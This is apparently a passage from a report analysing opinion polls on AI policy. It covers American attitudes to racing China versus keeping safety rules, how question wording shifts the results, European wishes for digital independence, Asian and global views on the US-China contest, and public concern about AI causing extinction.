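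The institute also asked about ten other worries about China, and between 71% and 82% of respondents expressed concern about each of the 11. More people were extremely concerned about China buying land in the United States (55%) than about it having better AI. Many respondents probably dislike or distrust China and expressed concern about whatever the interviewer mentioned. The 75% is therefore weak evidence of a specific fear of Chinese AI.

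Americans also rate competing with China below other goals for AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly under half thought competing with China was that important, a little fewer than said the same of promoting innovation. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

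None of these questions measures support for racing, because respondents didn't have to trade one goal off against another. A person can rate both human control and competition with China as extremely important, and can think AI is moving too fast everywhere without wanting the United States to slow down alone.

### What people choose when they cannot have everything

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 what the top priority for American AI policy should be, and 80% chose careful development over speed. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% also favored keeping safety rules in Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project.

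The polling firm Change Research has asked about trade-offs twice. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% wanted strict rules in March 2025. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A separate survey by the firm in February 2026 found that 70% of voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

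The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit, put several choices to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. On the other side of the debate, America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) presents a survey of 2,000 registered voters run with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

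The Politico Poll of September 2026 produced the result least favourable to caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that 63% of respondents saw "a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity", but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

In the table, quotation marks show the pollster's own words and the other entries are paraphrases:

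| Poll | Speed or freedom | Caution or restriction | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | "Rapid advancement", to keep the United States ahead of China and other countries | "Careful development", to deal with AI's possible risks and effects at home | 19% to 80% | Fox News |
| Gallup, 2025 | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules on safety and data security | Keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 9% to 80% | Gallup and its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project |
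| Change Research, March 2025 | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI becomes riskier | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | 20% to 62% | Change Research, with no client named |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Looser rules, to protect the lead over China | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research, with no client named |
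| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Help American companies develop AI quickly, with no new reviews | Review models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | 19% to 69% | AI Policy Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Give developers the freedom to innovate | Keep AI from enemies and maintain "America's strategic advantage" | 17% to 71% | AI Policy Institute |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" | Put limits on its development | 19% to 66% | America's New Majority Project |
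| Politico Poll, September 2026 | Do not accept falling behind | Slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk from AI | Split | Politico |

Most of these questions present caution as having very little downside. Fox News did not tell voters that careful development might let China get ahead, so some of the 80% may have expected the United States to be careful and still lead. Gallup mentioned slower development, but not that the United States could lose its lead. It also described the safety rules as something to keep, which makes them sound normal and removing them sound drastic.

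Only Change Research's April question and Politico's include falling behind in the cautious option, and their results differ. One possible reason is that "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down, since a voter can imagine American companies following strict rules and still working at full speed. Some of Politico's respondents may also have been taking sides for or against President Trump. By autumn 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was rejecting one because of China. The two polls also used different samples, and without the exact wording and percentages it is impossible to say how big the disagreement is.

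Summaries of trade-off polls can also overstate what people agreed to give up. Swartz writes that in March 2025 a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. But in the wording that Change Research published for that survey, the only drawback given for stricter rules is slower innovation. Unless the firm asked another, similar question, voters accepted a smaller sacrifice than Swartz describes.

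Democrats and Republicans differ more on questions about keeping the US lead in AI. Goddard quotes Politico as observing that Trump voters in particular gave priority to staying ahead of other countries, and Swartz reports a clear partisan gap in April. By contrast, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll said companies should have to build safety guardrails into their most advanced models. Republicans seem almost as worried about AI as Democrats, but they care more about the US staying ahead.

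### How naming China changes the answer

America's New Majority Project asked its main question twice in the same interview. At first, 19% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible and 66% wanted limits. The pollster then told respondents that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Chinese leadership in AI worried 43% more, while 36% chose rapid development in the United States. After one more question, about whether the Communist Party would honour an agreement to limit AI, the pollster repeated the original question, and 33% wanted speed and 50% wanted limits.

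Barely half now supported limits, and the lead over speed had shrunk from 47 points to 17. The poll had no comparison group that answered the same question twice without hearing about China, so it was not a true experiment. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of it. The poll also can't separate the effect of a possible Chinese lead from that of the question about broken agreements.

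In the sample, 43% thought Chinese leadership in AI was more dangerous than rapid American development, while 33% wanted the US to go as fast as possible. So at least 10% of the sample saw China as the greater risk but still did not favor going as fast as possible.

In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 80% of voters put protecting the public first and 19% put promoting innovation first, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). A Fox News poll the previous December found the same split, though its option for moving fast included a lead over China. At first glance, the two results suggest that naming China makes no difference.

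But the age pattern reversed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose careful development when the alternative was a lead over China. When the alternative was innovation, 66% of voters under 30 chose protection, compared with 88% of older voters. Young people may like innovation but care little about beating China, while older people may feel the opposite. If so, changing the alternative would have moved the two groups in opposite directions and left the total unchanged.

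Other polls support this explanation. Pew found that older Americans care far more than younger ones about leading in AI. In the America's New Majority Project survey, support for speed rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and older voters and from 16% to 36% in Generation X, the next generation down. It hardly changed in Generation Z, the youngest (34% to 35%). An argument about China therefore seems to persuade mainly people over about 45. However, Fox News changed more than the mention of China between its two polls, and the Generation Z sample was probably small.

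### Concrete harms, alternatives and sponsors

The AI Policy Institute's polling shows no clear evidence that people become more cautious when a question names a specific harm. When the institute named no harm and asked whether safety reviews of advanced models should be required or voluntary, 65% chose required. When it described reviews that would look for cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, 69% preferred them to a policy of helping companies develop AI quickly. The 4-point difference is too small to mean much.

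Support was lowest, at 59%, for government tests of national security risks, even though that question also named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The question included an argument that the tests could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI down. A question about a formal review process included a similar argument but named no particular harm, and 65% supported the process. Because the proposals differed, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of naming a harm. To measure that effect, a pollster would need to ask two random halves of the sample about the same proposal and name the harm to only one half.

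The alternative offered made a much bigger difference. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters about a proposal to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The ban was described the same way both times, so its support fell by 42 points only because a moderate alternative had replaced an extreme one. The same poll could therefore be truthfully cited as showing that most voters favour a ban or that only a fifth do.

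To most people who choose caution in a poll, "slowing down" seems to mean that companies keep building AI under rules. Respondents who told Fox News that development should be careful, for example, did not say that it should stop.

Pollsters can also make staying ahead of rivals part of the cautious option. In the AI Policy Institute's most popular trade-off of this kind, 71% chose a restrictive option that combined keeping AI away from enemies with maintaining America's strategic advantage. Someone who wanted the United States to dominate the world with AI could choose it. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a follow-up poll a week later, in which about two-thirds favored keeping AI from adversaries and 21% favored faster innovation. Both results are evidence of support for restricting exports, but they don't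 show whether voters would accept a smaller American lead.

The institute had used similar wording in a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, which TIME reported. In that poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so that option also offered a national security benefit.

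On another question in the 2024 poll, half of the voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. TIME counts the first answer as a vote for caution, but some of those who chose it may have wanted AI dominance for the sake of safety, because the United States would need dominance to stop every other country from building powerful AI.

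The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME, so it has an interest in finding that voters want one. It also relies on online volunteers. In its poll, respondents preferred caution to speed by 69% to 19%. America's New Majority Project, which would presumably have been pleased to find support for speed, found a preference for caution of 66% to 19% when it first asked. Gallup's poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on competition with China, found one of 80% to 9%. Sponsors with such different aims are unlikely to have found the same majority by accident.

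Sponsors have more influence over the follow-up questions than over the basic question. The New Majority Project asked about Chinese leadership in AI, and its summary begins with the 43% who see that as the greater risk. The AI Policy Institute asked about off switches and losing control. In one item, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. Respondents who doubted that the risk was serious but wanted Congress to be prepared had no good answer, so the 84% is probably too high.

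### How many people want the lead and fear the technology

Most of these polls were published only as totals, but the totals can still show that many people hold both views. Suppose 79 out of 100 people want their country to have the best AI and 80 want to keep safety rules. Only 20 do not want the rules, so at least 59 of the 79 who want the best AI must also want the rules.

If a% of a sample hold one view and b% hold another, at least (a + b − 100)% hold both, and at most the smaller of the two percentages do. The minimum gives no information when a and b add up to less than 100. Both figures must come from the same sample, so this rule does not apply to the Reagan Institute's 75% and Fox News's 80%.

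| Survey | Want to lead | Other view | Hold both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 79% think it important to have more advanced AI than other countries | 80% would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 59% |
| Gallup, 2025 | 79%, as above | 60% distrust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions | 39% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 71% put strategic advantage and keeping AI from enemies above developers' freedom | 84% agree that losing control is a serious risk for Congress to address | 55% |
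| Change Research, March 2025 | 65% think preserving the lead over China is a worthwhile goal | 62% want strict rules even if they slow innovation | 27% |

The AI Policy Institute's 55% comes closest to the share of people who both want an American lead and fear losing control of AI, but it depends on the leading statement about Congress. Gallup's figures are more reliable, but they measure distrust of AI to be fair, which is a much milder worry than fearing that nobody can stop it. The Associated Press and NORC asked about human control directly. If 45% of their respondents thought competing with China was highly important and 80% thought human control was, at least 25% thought both were.

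The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on support for racing. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer safety rules. At least 70% therefore wanted the lead without choosing speed (79 − 9), and at most about one in nine of those who wanted the lead chose speed. Citing the 79% as support for racing would greatly overstate that support.

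That limit applies only to Gallup's question, which did not require respondents to imagine China winning. Politico's respondents had to consider falling behind. If "split" means that about half rejected slowing down, at least 13% of the sample (63 + 50 − 100) saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity and still did not want to slow down.

This position can be consistent. A person might think that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would build the same dangerous systems a year later, leaving the world no safer and the United States weaker. Someone who reasons this way doesn't think racing adds to the danger. To measure willingness to accept more risk, a pollster must therefore also tell respondents what China would do if the United States slowed down.

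### Slowing down together

Americans have mixed views on whether China would slow down too. In the 2024 New Majority Project survey, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party at all to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. But in a poll for the centre-left think tank Third Way, 69% of voters wanted to work with China where the two countries' interests aligned. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha 2026), which reports the poll, includes no question about AI. A voter could hold both opinions and want an agreement with strict inspections.

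Support for international rules on AI is moderate. When the AI Policy Institute asked about developing shared safety standards with other countries, and included the objection that China would continue to develop AI without restrictions, 55% were in favour and 26% against. A May 2026 Fox News poll found voters almost evenly divided between coordinating regulation with other countries (51%) and acting independently (49%), with six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other. Neither question was about an agreement with China. The institute's question mentioned allies in the argument for shared standards, and China only in the argument against.

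The best-known experiment on this subject is from 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how messages about an AI arms race affected Americans' views, with funding from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how it worked. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

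- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

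On average, respondents agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two ratings was only −0.05, so a person's view of one barely predicted their view of the other. Most respondents evidently did not see racing and cooperating as opposites. Zhang and Dafoe could detect this because they let respondents agree with both, which a forced choice like Fox News's does not allow.

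Only the warning with the Musk quotation made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article in favour of investment did not noticeably increase agreement, perhaps because everyone, including the comparison group, had read about an arms race with China before the articles appeared.

The effect of the Musk article is weak evidence that warnings work. The article with the Hawking quotation also warned of a catastrophic war and had no similar effect. Respondents may have reacted to Musk himself, or to Hawking's more hopeful message. The effect could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested three articles against two statements. If none of the articles had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 95% level would still be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

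The experiment also took place four years before ChatGPT came out, when most Americans had never used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. The introduction described an arms race in surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda, and both warnings were about a catastrophic war between countries, not about people losing control of AI. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fear of losing control would make Americans more willing to cooperate with China.

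## What people in Europe and other countries want from the US-China contest

Most countries have no realistic chance of leading in AI. Even Britain's chances of competing with the United States and China are slim, according to a Tony Blair Institute researcher in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. People in these countries may fear depending on someone else's AI, because its owner could withdraw it, raise the price or demand favours in return.

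Fear of depending on another country's AI is different from fear of attack or fear of the technology itself. Suppose a hospital in Aarhus reads its scans with an American model. If Washington ordered the company to stop serving Denmark, the hospital would be in trouble even though the software worked and nobody had attacked anyone. Someone who fears attack might worry that a foreign army will use AI to shut down the hospital's power supply, while someone who fears the technology might worry that the model will miss tumours or put radiologists out of work. Switching to a Danish model would end the dependence, but the new model could still miss tumours.

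The fear of depending on others' AI disappears when one's own side makes it, but it can apply equally to the United States and China. It also gives people little reason to race, because a European hospital, for example, only needs a European model that is good enough to switch to, even if it isn't the best in the world.

In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off foreign access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, according to *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). The main European polls on dependence date from February and March, so they do not measure how people reacted.

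### What Europeans would pay for independence

In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 82% of EU citizens wanted less dependence on non-EU digital suppliers, and 85% supported investment in digital infrastructure developed within the EU (European Commission, 2026). Womandigital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that a smaller share, 58%, would switch to an EU-based provider if it meant "slightly higher costs". At least 24% (82 − 58) therefore wanted less dependence but did not say they would pay slightly more for it.

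Willingness to pay was highest in Denmark (76%), Sweden (73%) and Croatia (73%), and lowest in Bulgaria (45%), Czechia (45%) and Estonia (35%). Income cannot fully explain the differences, since Croatia is much poorer than Denmark. Trindade Pereira quotes the Swedish researcher Johan Linåker, who cites American threats against Greenland as one reason for the strong feeling in Denmark. Linåker adds that people in some eastern European countries see digital tools as a commodity and have other priorities.

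Younger Europeans were the most willing to switch. In the United States, Pew found that young adults cared least about leading in AI. The two questions are too different to compare directly, but independence and leadership may appeal to different people.

Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) found people much more willing to bear costs. The French polling firm surveyed a quota sample of 6,698 people online in six EU countries from 13 to 21 March 2026. It found that 87% wanted Europe to become "more self-reliant and less dependent on other major powers", even at a higher economic cost. Agreement ranged from 73% in Italy to 94% in Spain.

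The Eurobarometer's 58% is probably a better guide to what people would pay for technology. Cluster17's statement also covered energy and defence, and the "economic cost" it mentioned could fall on somebody else. The Eurobarometer asked people about changing their own provider, although it mentioned only a slight increase in cost.

The eupinions (2026) survey, run in all 27 EU countries by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that 67% of respondents thought their country depended on China. Of those, 77% supported reducing that dependence even at economic cost, so about 52% of all respondents held both views (0.67 × 0.77). The question was about dependence in general rather than AI specifically.

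Many Europeans also doubt that independence is possible. YouGov surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain from 6 to 16 March. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports that just over 60% thought replacing American digital services with European ones was a good idea and 13% a bad one. But 41% called it unrealistic and 40% realistic. Germans were the most pessimistic, with 51% calling it unrealistic, though only 12% thought it was a bad idea. In France, 45% thought it was realistic and 32% did not. Poles were the least enthusiastic, with about half in favour and 38% undecided.

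YouGov asked about data storage, video calls, email and payments, which are easier to replace than the most advanced AI models. The Italian polling firm SWG asked about AI, and 55% of citizens gave priority to investing in it to avoid dependence on other countries (Luna 2026, *The urgent need for Europe*).

These results provide little evidence about whether Europeans would accept slower progress to have their own AI. The questions were about financial cost, but the more likely drawback is lower quality, at least at first. A pollster could ask whether people would use a European model that was a year behind the best American one.

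### Whether the United States now worries people more than China

In parts of Europe it does, on at least one measure. Cluster17 asked whether each country was primarily a close ally, a partner, a competitor or a threat to Europe:

| Respondents in | US a threat | China a threat | US a competitor or threat | China a competitor or threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 51% | 25% | 67% | 68% |
| Italy | 46% | 20% | 64% | 65% |
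| Belgium | 42% | 38% | 67% | 82% |
| France | 37% | 43% | 66% | 84% |
| Germany | 30% | 23% | 62% | 85% |
| Poland | 13% | 37% | 26% | 64% |
| All six | 36% | 29% | 60% | 75% |

In Spain and Italy, about twice as many people called the United States a threat as said the same of China. Germans also chose the United States more often, while the four-point gap in Belgium could be due to chance. But when "competitor" and "threat" answers are added together, China's total equals or exceeds that of the United States in every country. "Threat" is closer to fear, since people can call a country a competitor without being afraid of it.

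The United States and Israel were carrying out a military operation against Iran during the poll, so most respondents probably did not have AI in mind. Disapproval of the operation was 66% overall and highest in Italy, Belgium and Spain, where people were also most likely to call the United States a threat. Most respondents (81%) were worried that the conflict would raise their household energy bills.

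On technology, Cluster17 found that people still distrusted China more. Only 16% trusted American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 7% trusted Chinese ones, which scored lower in all six countries. At least 77% distrusted both (84% + 93% − 100%), so Europeans who want to avoid American technology are unlikely to see Chinese technology as the solution.

SWG's survey came closer to measuring fear of a cut-off than questions about distrust over data do. *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (longform.social, 2026) reports that 86% thought it likely that the United States could restrict Europe's access. Luna's article, in an automatic translation from Italian, makes the weaker claim that almost nine in ten consider a cut-off "a plausible hypothesis". The 59% who described it as already a "real and concrete risk" may be more informative. Neither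 account gives an equivalent figure for China, so they don't show which country worries Europeans more.

Europeans' general opinion of the United States has worsened. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports that 11% of Europeans saw the US as an ally in the European Council on Foreign Relations' latest survey, down from 16% six months earlier. Europeans who no longer see the US as an ally have more reason to worry about relying on American AI, but they may never have thought about that reliance.

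In one Australian poll, whether people worried more about the United States or China depended on the kind of threat. The University of Technology Sydney's Australia-China Relations Institute surveyed 2,045 people, as The Australia Today reports in *Australians are markedly more worried about the US, still wary about China*. For the first time in the poll's five years, more people thought the United States would force Australia to pick a side (57%) than thought China would (51%). But more were concerned about Chinese interference in Australia (around 64%) than about US interference (54%).

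In the Lowy Institute (2026) poll, 31% of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world and 28% trusted China, compared with a 16-point gap a year earlier. But 62% expected China to become a military threat within 20 years. Australians seem to worry about pressure from the United States and attack by China, and a single question about which country they fear more would not distinguish between these worries.

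### What the Mandate survey measured

The polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Social Europe, an online magazine, reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% across continental Europe.

The continental Europeans were not necessarily enthusiastic, as between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. YouGov found a similar divide in another set of countries, with people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States more negative than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. So the divide seems real, although opinion also varies within the continent. In Cluster17's poll, which had no neutral option, 63% of Spaniards but only 36% of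 French respondents expected AI to bring more benefits than risks.

Social Europe suggests that continental Europeans are less negative partly because Europe is not leading the race and has not yet felt the downsides. For example, 63% of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news, and the European figures were a third to a half of that. This explanation does not work well for Britain, Australia or Canada, which are not leading the race either. People there read much of the same English-language news as Americans, which may matter more.

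The survey's reported questions covered AI's effects, chatbot use and data centres, so it does not directly measure views on dominance. Continental Europeans can dislike AI less and still mind who controls it. Spaniards were the most positive about AI in Cluster17's poll, but 86% distrusted American technology companies with their data. Germans were more positive about AI than the French, yet slightly more of them distrusted American companies (91% to 87%).

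People who like AI may have more reason to fear dependence. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 37% of Britons. If most of those chatbots are American, being cut off from them would disrupt many more lives in Spain than in Britain.

### Which power people in other regions would choose

The best-known survey on choosing between the two powers covers Southeast Asia, but it asked about alignment in general rather than AI. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, surveyed 2,008 people online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) report in *The State of Southeast Asia* that 52% would choose China and 48% the United States if the region had to align with one of them.

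The respondents were academics, officials, businesspeople and others who might influence policy, so the result does not represent the general public. The average gives Timor-Leste's roughly 66 respondents as much weight as Indonesia's 236. The institute included Timor-Leste in the average for the first time this year, which could explain part of the change since 2025, when the United States was narrowly ahead.

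The average hides differences between countries. According to The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner*, support for China was strongest in countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, while the Philippines, Myanmar and Vietnam preferred the United States. In the Public First poll, Indonesians also thought China was ahead in AI and Vietnamese thought the United States was, but two countries are too few to show that people choose the side they expect to win.

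Lin and colleagues found that more respondents trusted the United States (44%) than China (40%), even though more chose China when forced to pick between the two. Many may have chosen China because their economies depend on it. Respondents trusted Japan (66%) and the EU (56%) more than either power, but the forced choice did not include them. When asked how to deal with pressure from the two powers, 55% preferred to strengthen their region's own unity and resilience.

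Southeast Asian governments now face this choice over AI. NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American plan for an AI supply chain without China, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a rival Chinese body. The ISEAS survey had no question about which one people would join.

RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports a survey of adult Singapore residents about AI. They trusted their own government, universities and armed forces to oversee it, but had little confidence in the United States, China or international organisations. They also widely supported AI research and development in Singapore. This suggests that many Singaporeans want their country to help develop AI without joining either side, although their support for research does not show that they support a race.

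Polls in Africa and Latin America provide even less evidence about which side people favor. Pew measured trust in the three powers in several countries in both regions, but the Southeast Asian figures show that inferring a preferred side from trust is risky.

### Safety, innovation and international rules

The European Commission reports that 80% of Europeans want AI carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrains developers. Gallup found that the same share of Americans want to keep safety rules, but the two results are hard to compare because Gallup asked about accepting slower progress, not constraints on developers.

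British opinion is divided when a question mentions losing ground to China, as American opinion was in Politico's poll. When Public First asked British adults to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development. The survey had just over 2,000 respondents, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), so chance could explain the four-point gap. The British choice also involved giving up a place near the front, whereas Americans would be giving up first place.

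*Governing Artificial Intelligence* allows a fair comparison because it used the same questions in a conjoint experiment across seven countries. In December 2025, 14,239 people each saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose between the proposals in each pair. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

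| Country | Safety or innovation | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | International |
| South Africa | Safety | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| China | No clear preference | National |

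Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.06 ÷ 0.57). International rules were favoured by only about 3 points, equivalent to roughly 53% in a direct comparison, though the gap was wider for military AI. Respondents who clicked at random would have pulled all these shares towards 50%.

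Americans were among the most cautious, along with Germans and Britons. The main difference was that Americans had no preference for international rules. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but chance would produce a lean that large about 7% of the time. People in the two leading countries may be less keen on international rules because they have more to lose from them. The experiment did not test this explanation, and none of the proposals mentioned a rival's lead.

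*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports an earlier experiment on what people want from an international agreement on AI. The researchers surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They varied how many countries would take part, how the agreement would be enforced, what it would cover and who proposed it. The proposer could be the United Nations, the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together.

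People preferred agreements with many members and some enforcement, and in all six countries they favoured proposals led by the United Nations. Even in the United States and China, people did not seem to insist that their own government write the rules. This is consistent with the Chinese preference for national rules in the later experiment, because Gallego and colleagues let people choose only between two international agreements.

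People can support international rules without wanting AI to slow down, since an agreement could ban autonomous weapons or protect personal data while companies kept building more powerful models. There is much less evidence on support for a slowdown outside the United States than inside it. In the 2024 survey of elite Chinese students, more opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months than supported it. In Britain, Public First found that more people thought banning new AI research was a bad idea than a good one, which was true of no other policy it tested. King's College London found that most people in the UK supported closely regulating AI companies even if this slowed development, but that is a national policy, and a slowdown would be a side effect rather than its aim.

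People in countries that are behind in AI might have mixed feelings about an agreement to slow its development. They have no lead to lose, and their own companies could have time to catch up. But an agreement that stopped everyone from building more powerful models could make the American and Chinese advantage permanent. A pollster would need to specify whether countries that are behind could keep developing AI until they caught up, because a Brazilian who feared dependence on foreign AI might support an agreement only if it allowed this.

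## Whether different publics fear the same catastrophe

People who disagree about which country should lead in AI might still fear the same disaster. A Danish hospital manager may worry about American suppliers and a Chinese engineer about American export controls, but an AI system that wiped out humanity would kill them both. An outcome has to pass three tests before it counts as a catastrophe that both their countries recognise:

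1. Severity: people in each country would regard it as disastrous.
2. Neutrality: they would regard it as disastrous whoever brought it about.
3. Priority: they rank it above ordinary worries, such as prices and crime.

The obvious candidates are loss of control, power concentration and a rival's dominance.

### Extinction and loss of control

Most poll questions relevant to loss of control are about its most extreme result, human extinction. Hardly anyone would call extinction tolerable, so it passes the severity test. The polls measure how likely or how worrying people find it, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

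In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in total. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but these answers don't show how large they think the risk is.

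Far fewer people expect AI to cause human extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken around the start of June, in which 27% said this was likely. The two polls had different respondents, but together they suggest that many Americans are concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, which is as reasonable as insuring a house against a fire they do not expect.

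YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. That was 32 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure, even though YouGov's question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons. The difference probably arose largely because YouGov's "will cause the end" is a much stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten".

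Politico asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Spain about the risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Vesti.az's Russian-language news story *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries saw AI as a threat to humanity"). Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% rated the risk as almost inevitable, substantial or moderate, while between 22% and 33% rated it very low or saw none. On average, 12% chose "almost inevitable" and 26% "moderate". Excluding the moderate answers, the average share who rated the risk as substantial or almost inevitable was between 29% and 39%.

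| Poll | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Americans | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico, as reported by Vesti.az | Six countries | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 55–65% |
| YouGov | Americans | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
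| The Argument | US registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, as reported by Vesti.az | Six countries | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 12% on average |

These figures could all be accurate, because they measure different degrees of belief. Headlines often obscure these differences. The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), for example, doesn't indicate how likely those Americans think that outcome is.

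Small percentages for extreme opinions call for extra caution because a few careless respondents can inflate them. Roser cites a poll of online volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, only 3% did. If Politico also used volunteers, careless answers could make up a good part of the 12%.

The five American surveys that Roser compares all used random samples, but the questions in the comparison are much milder. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Both parties leaned toward concern, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. But people can be more concerned than excited because of AI's effect on homework or electricity bills, so the 52%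 doesn't measure how many people fear a catastrophe. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society.

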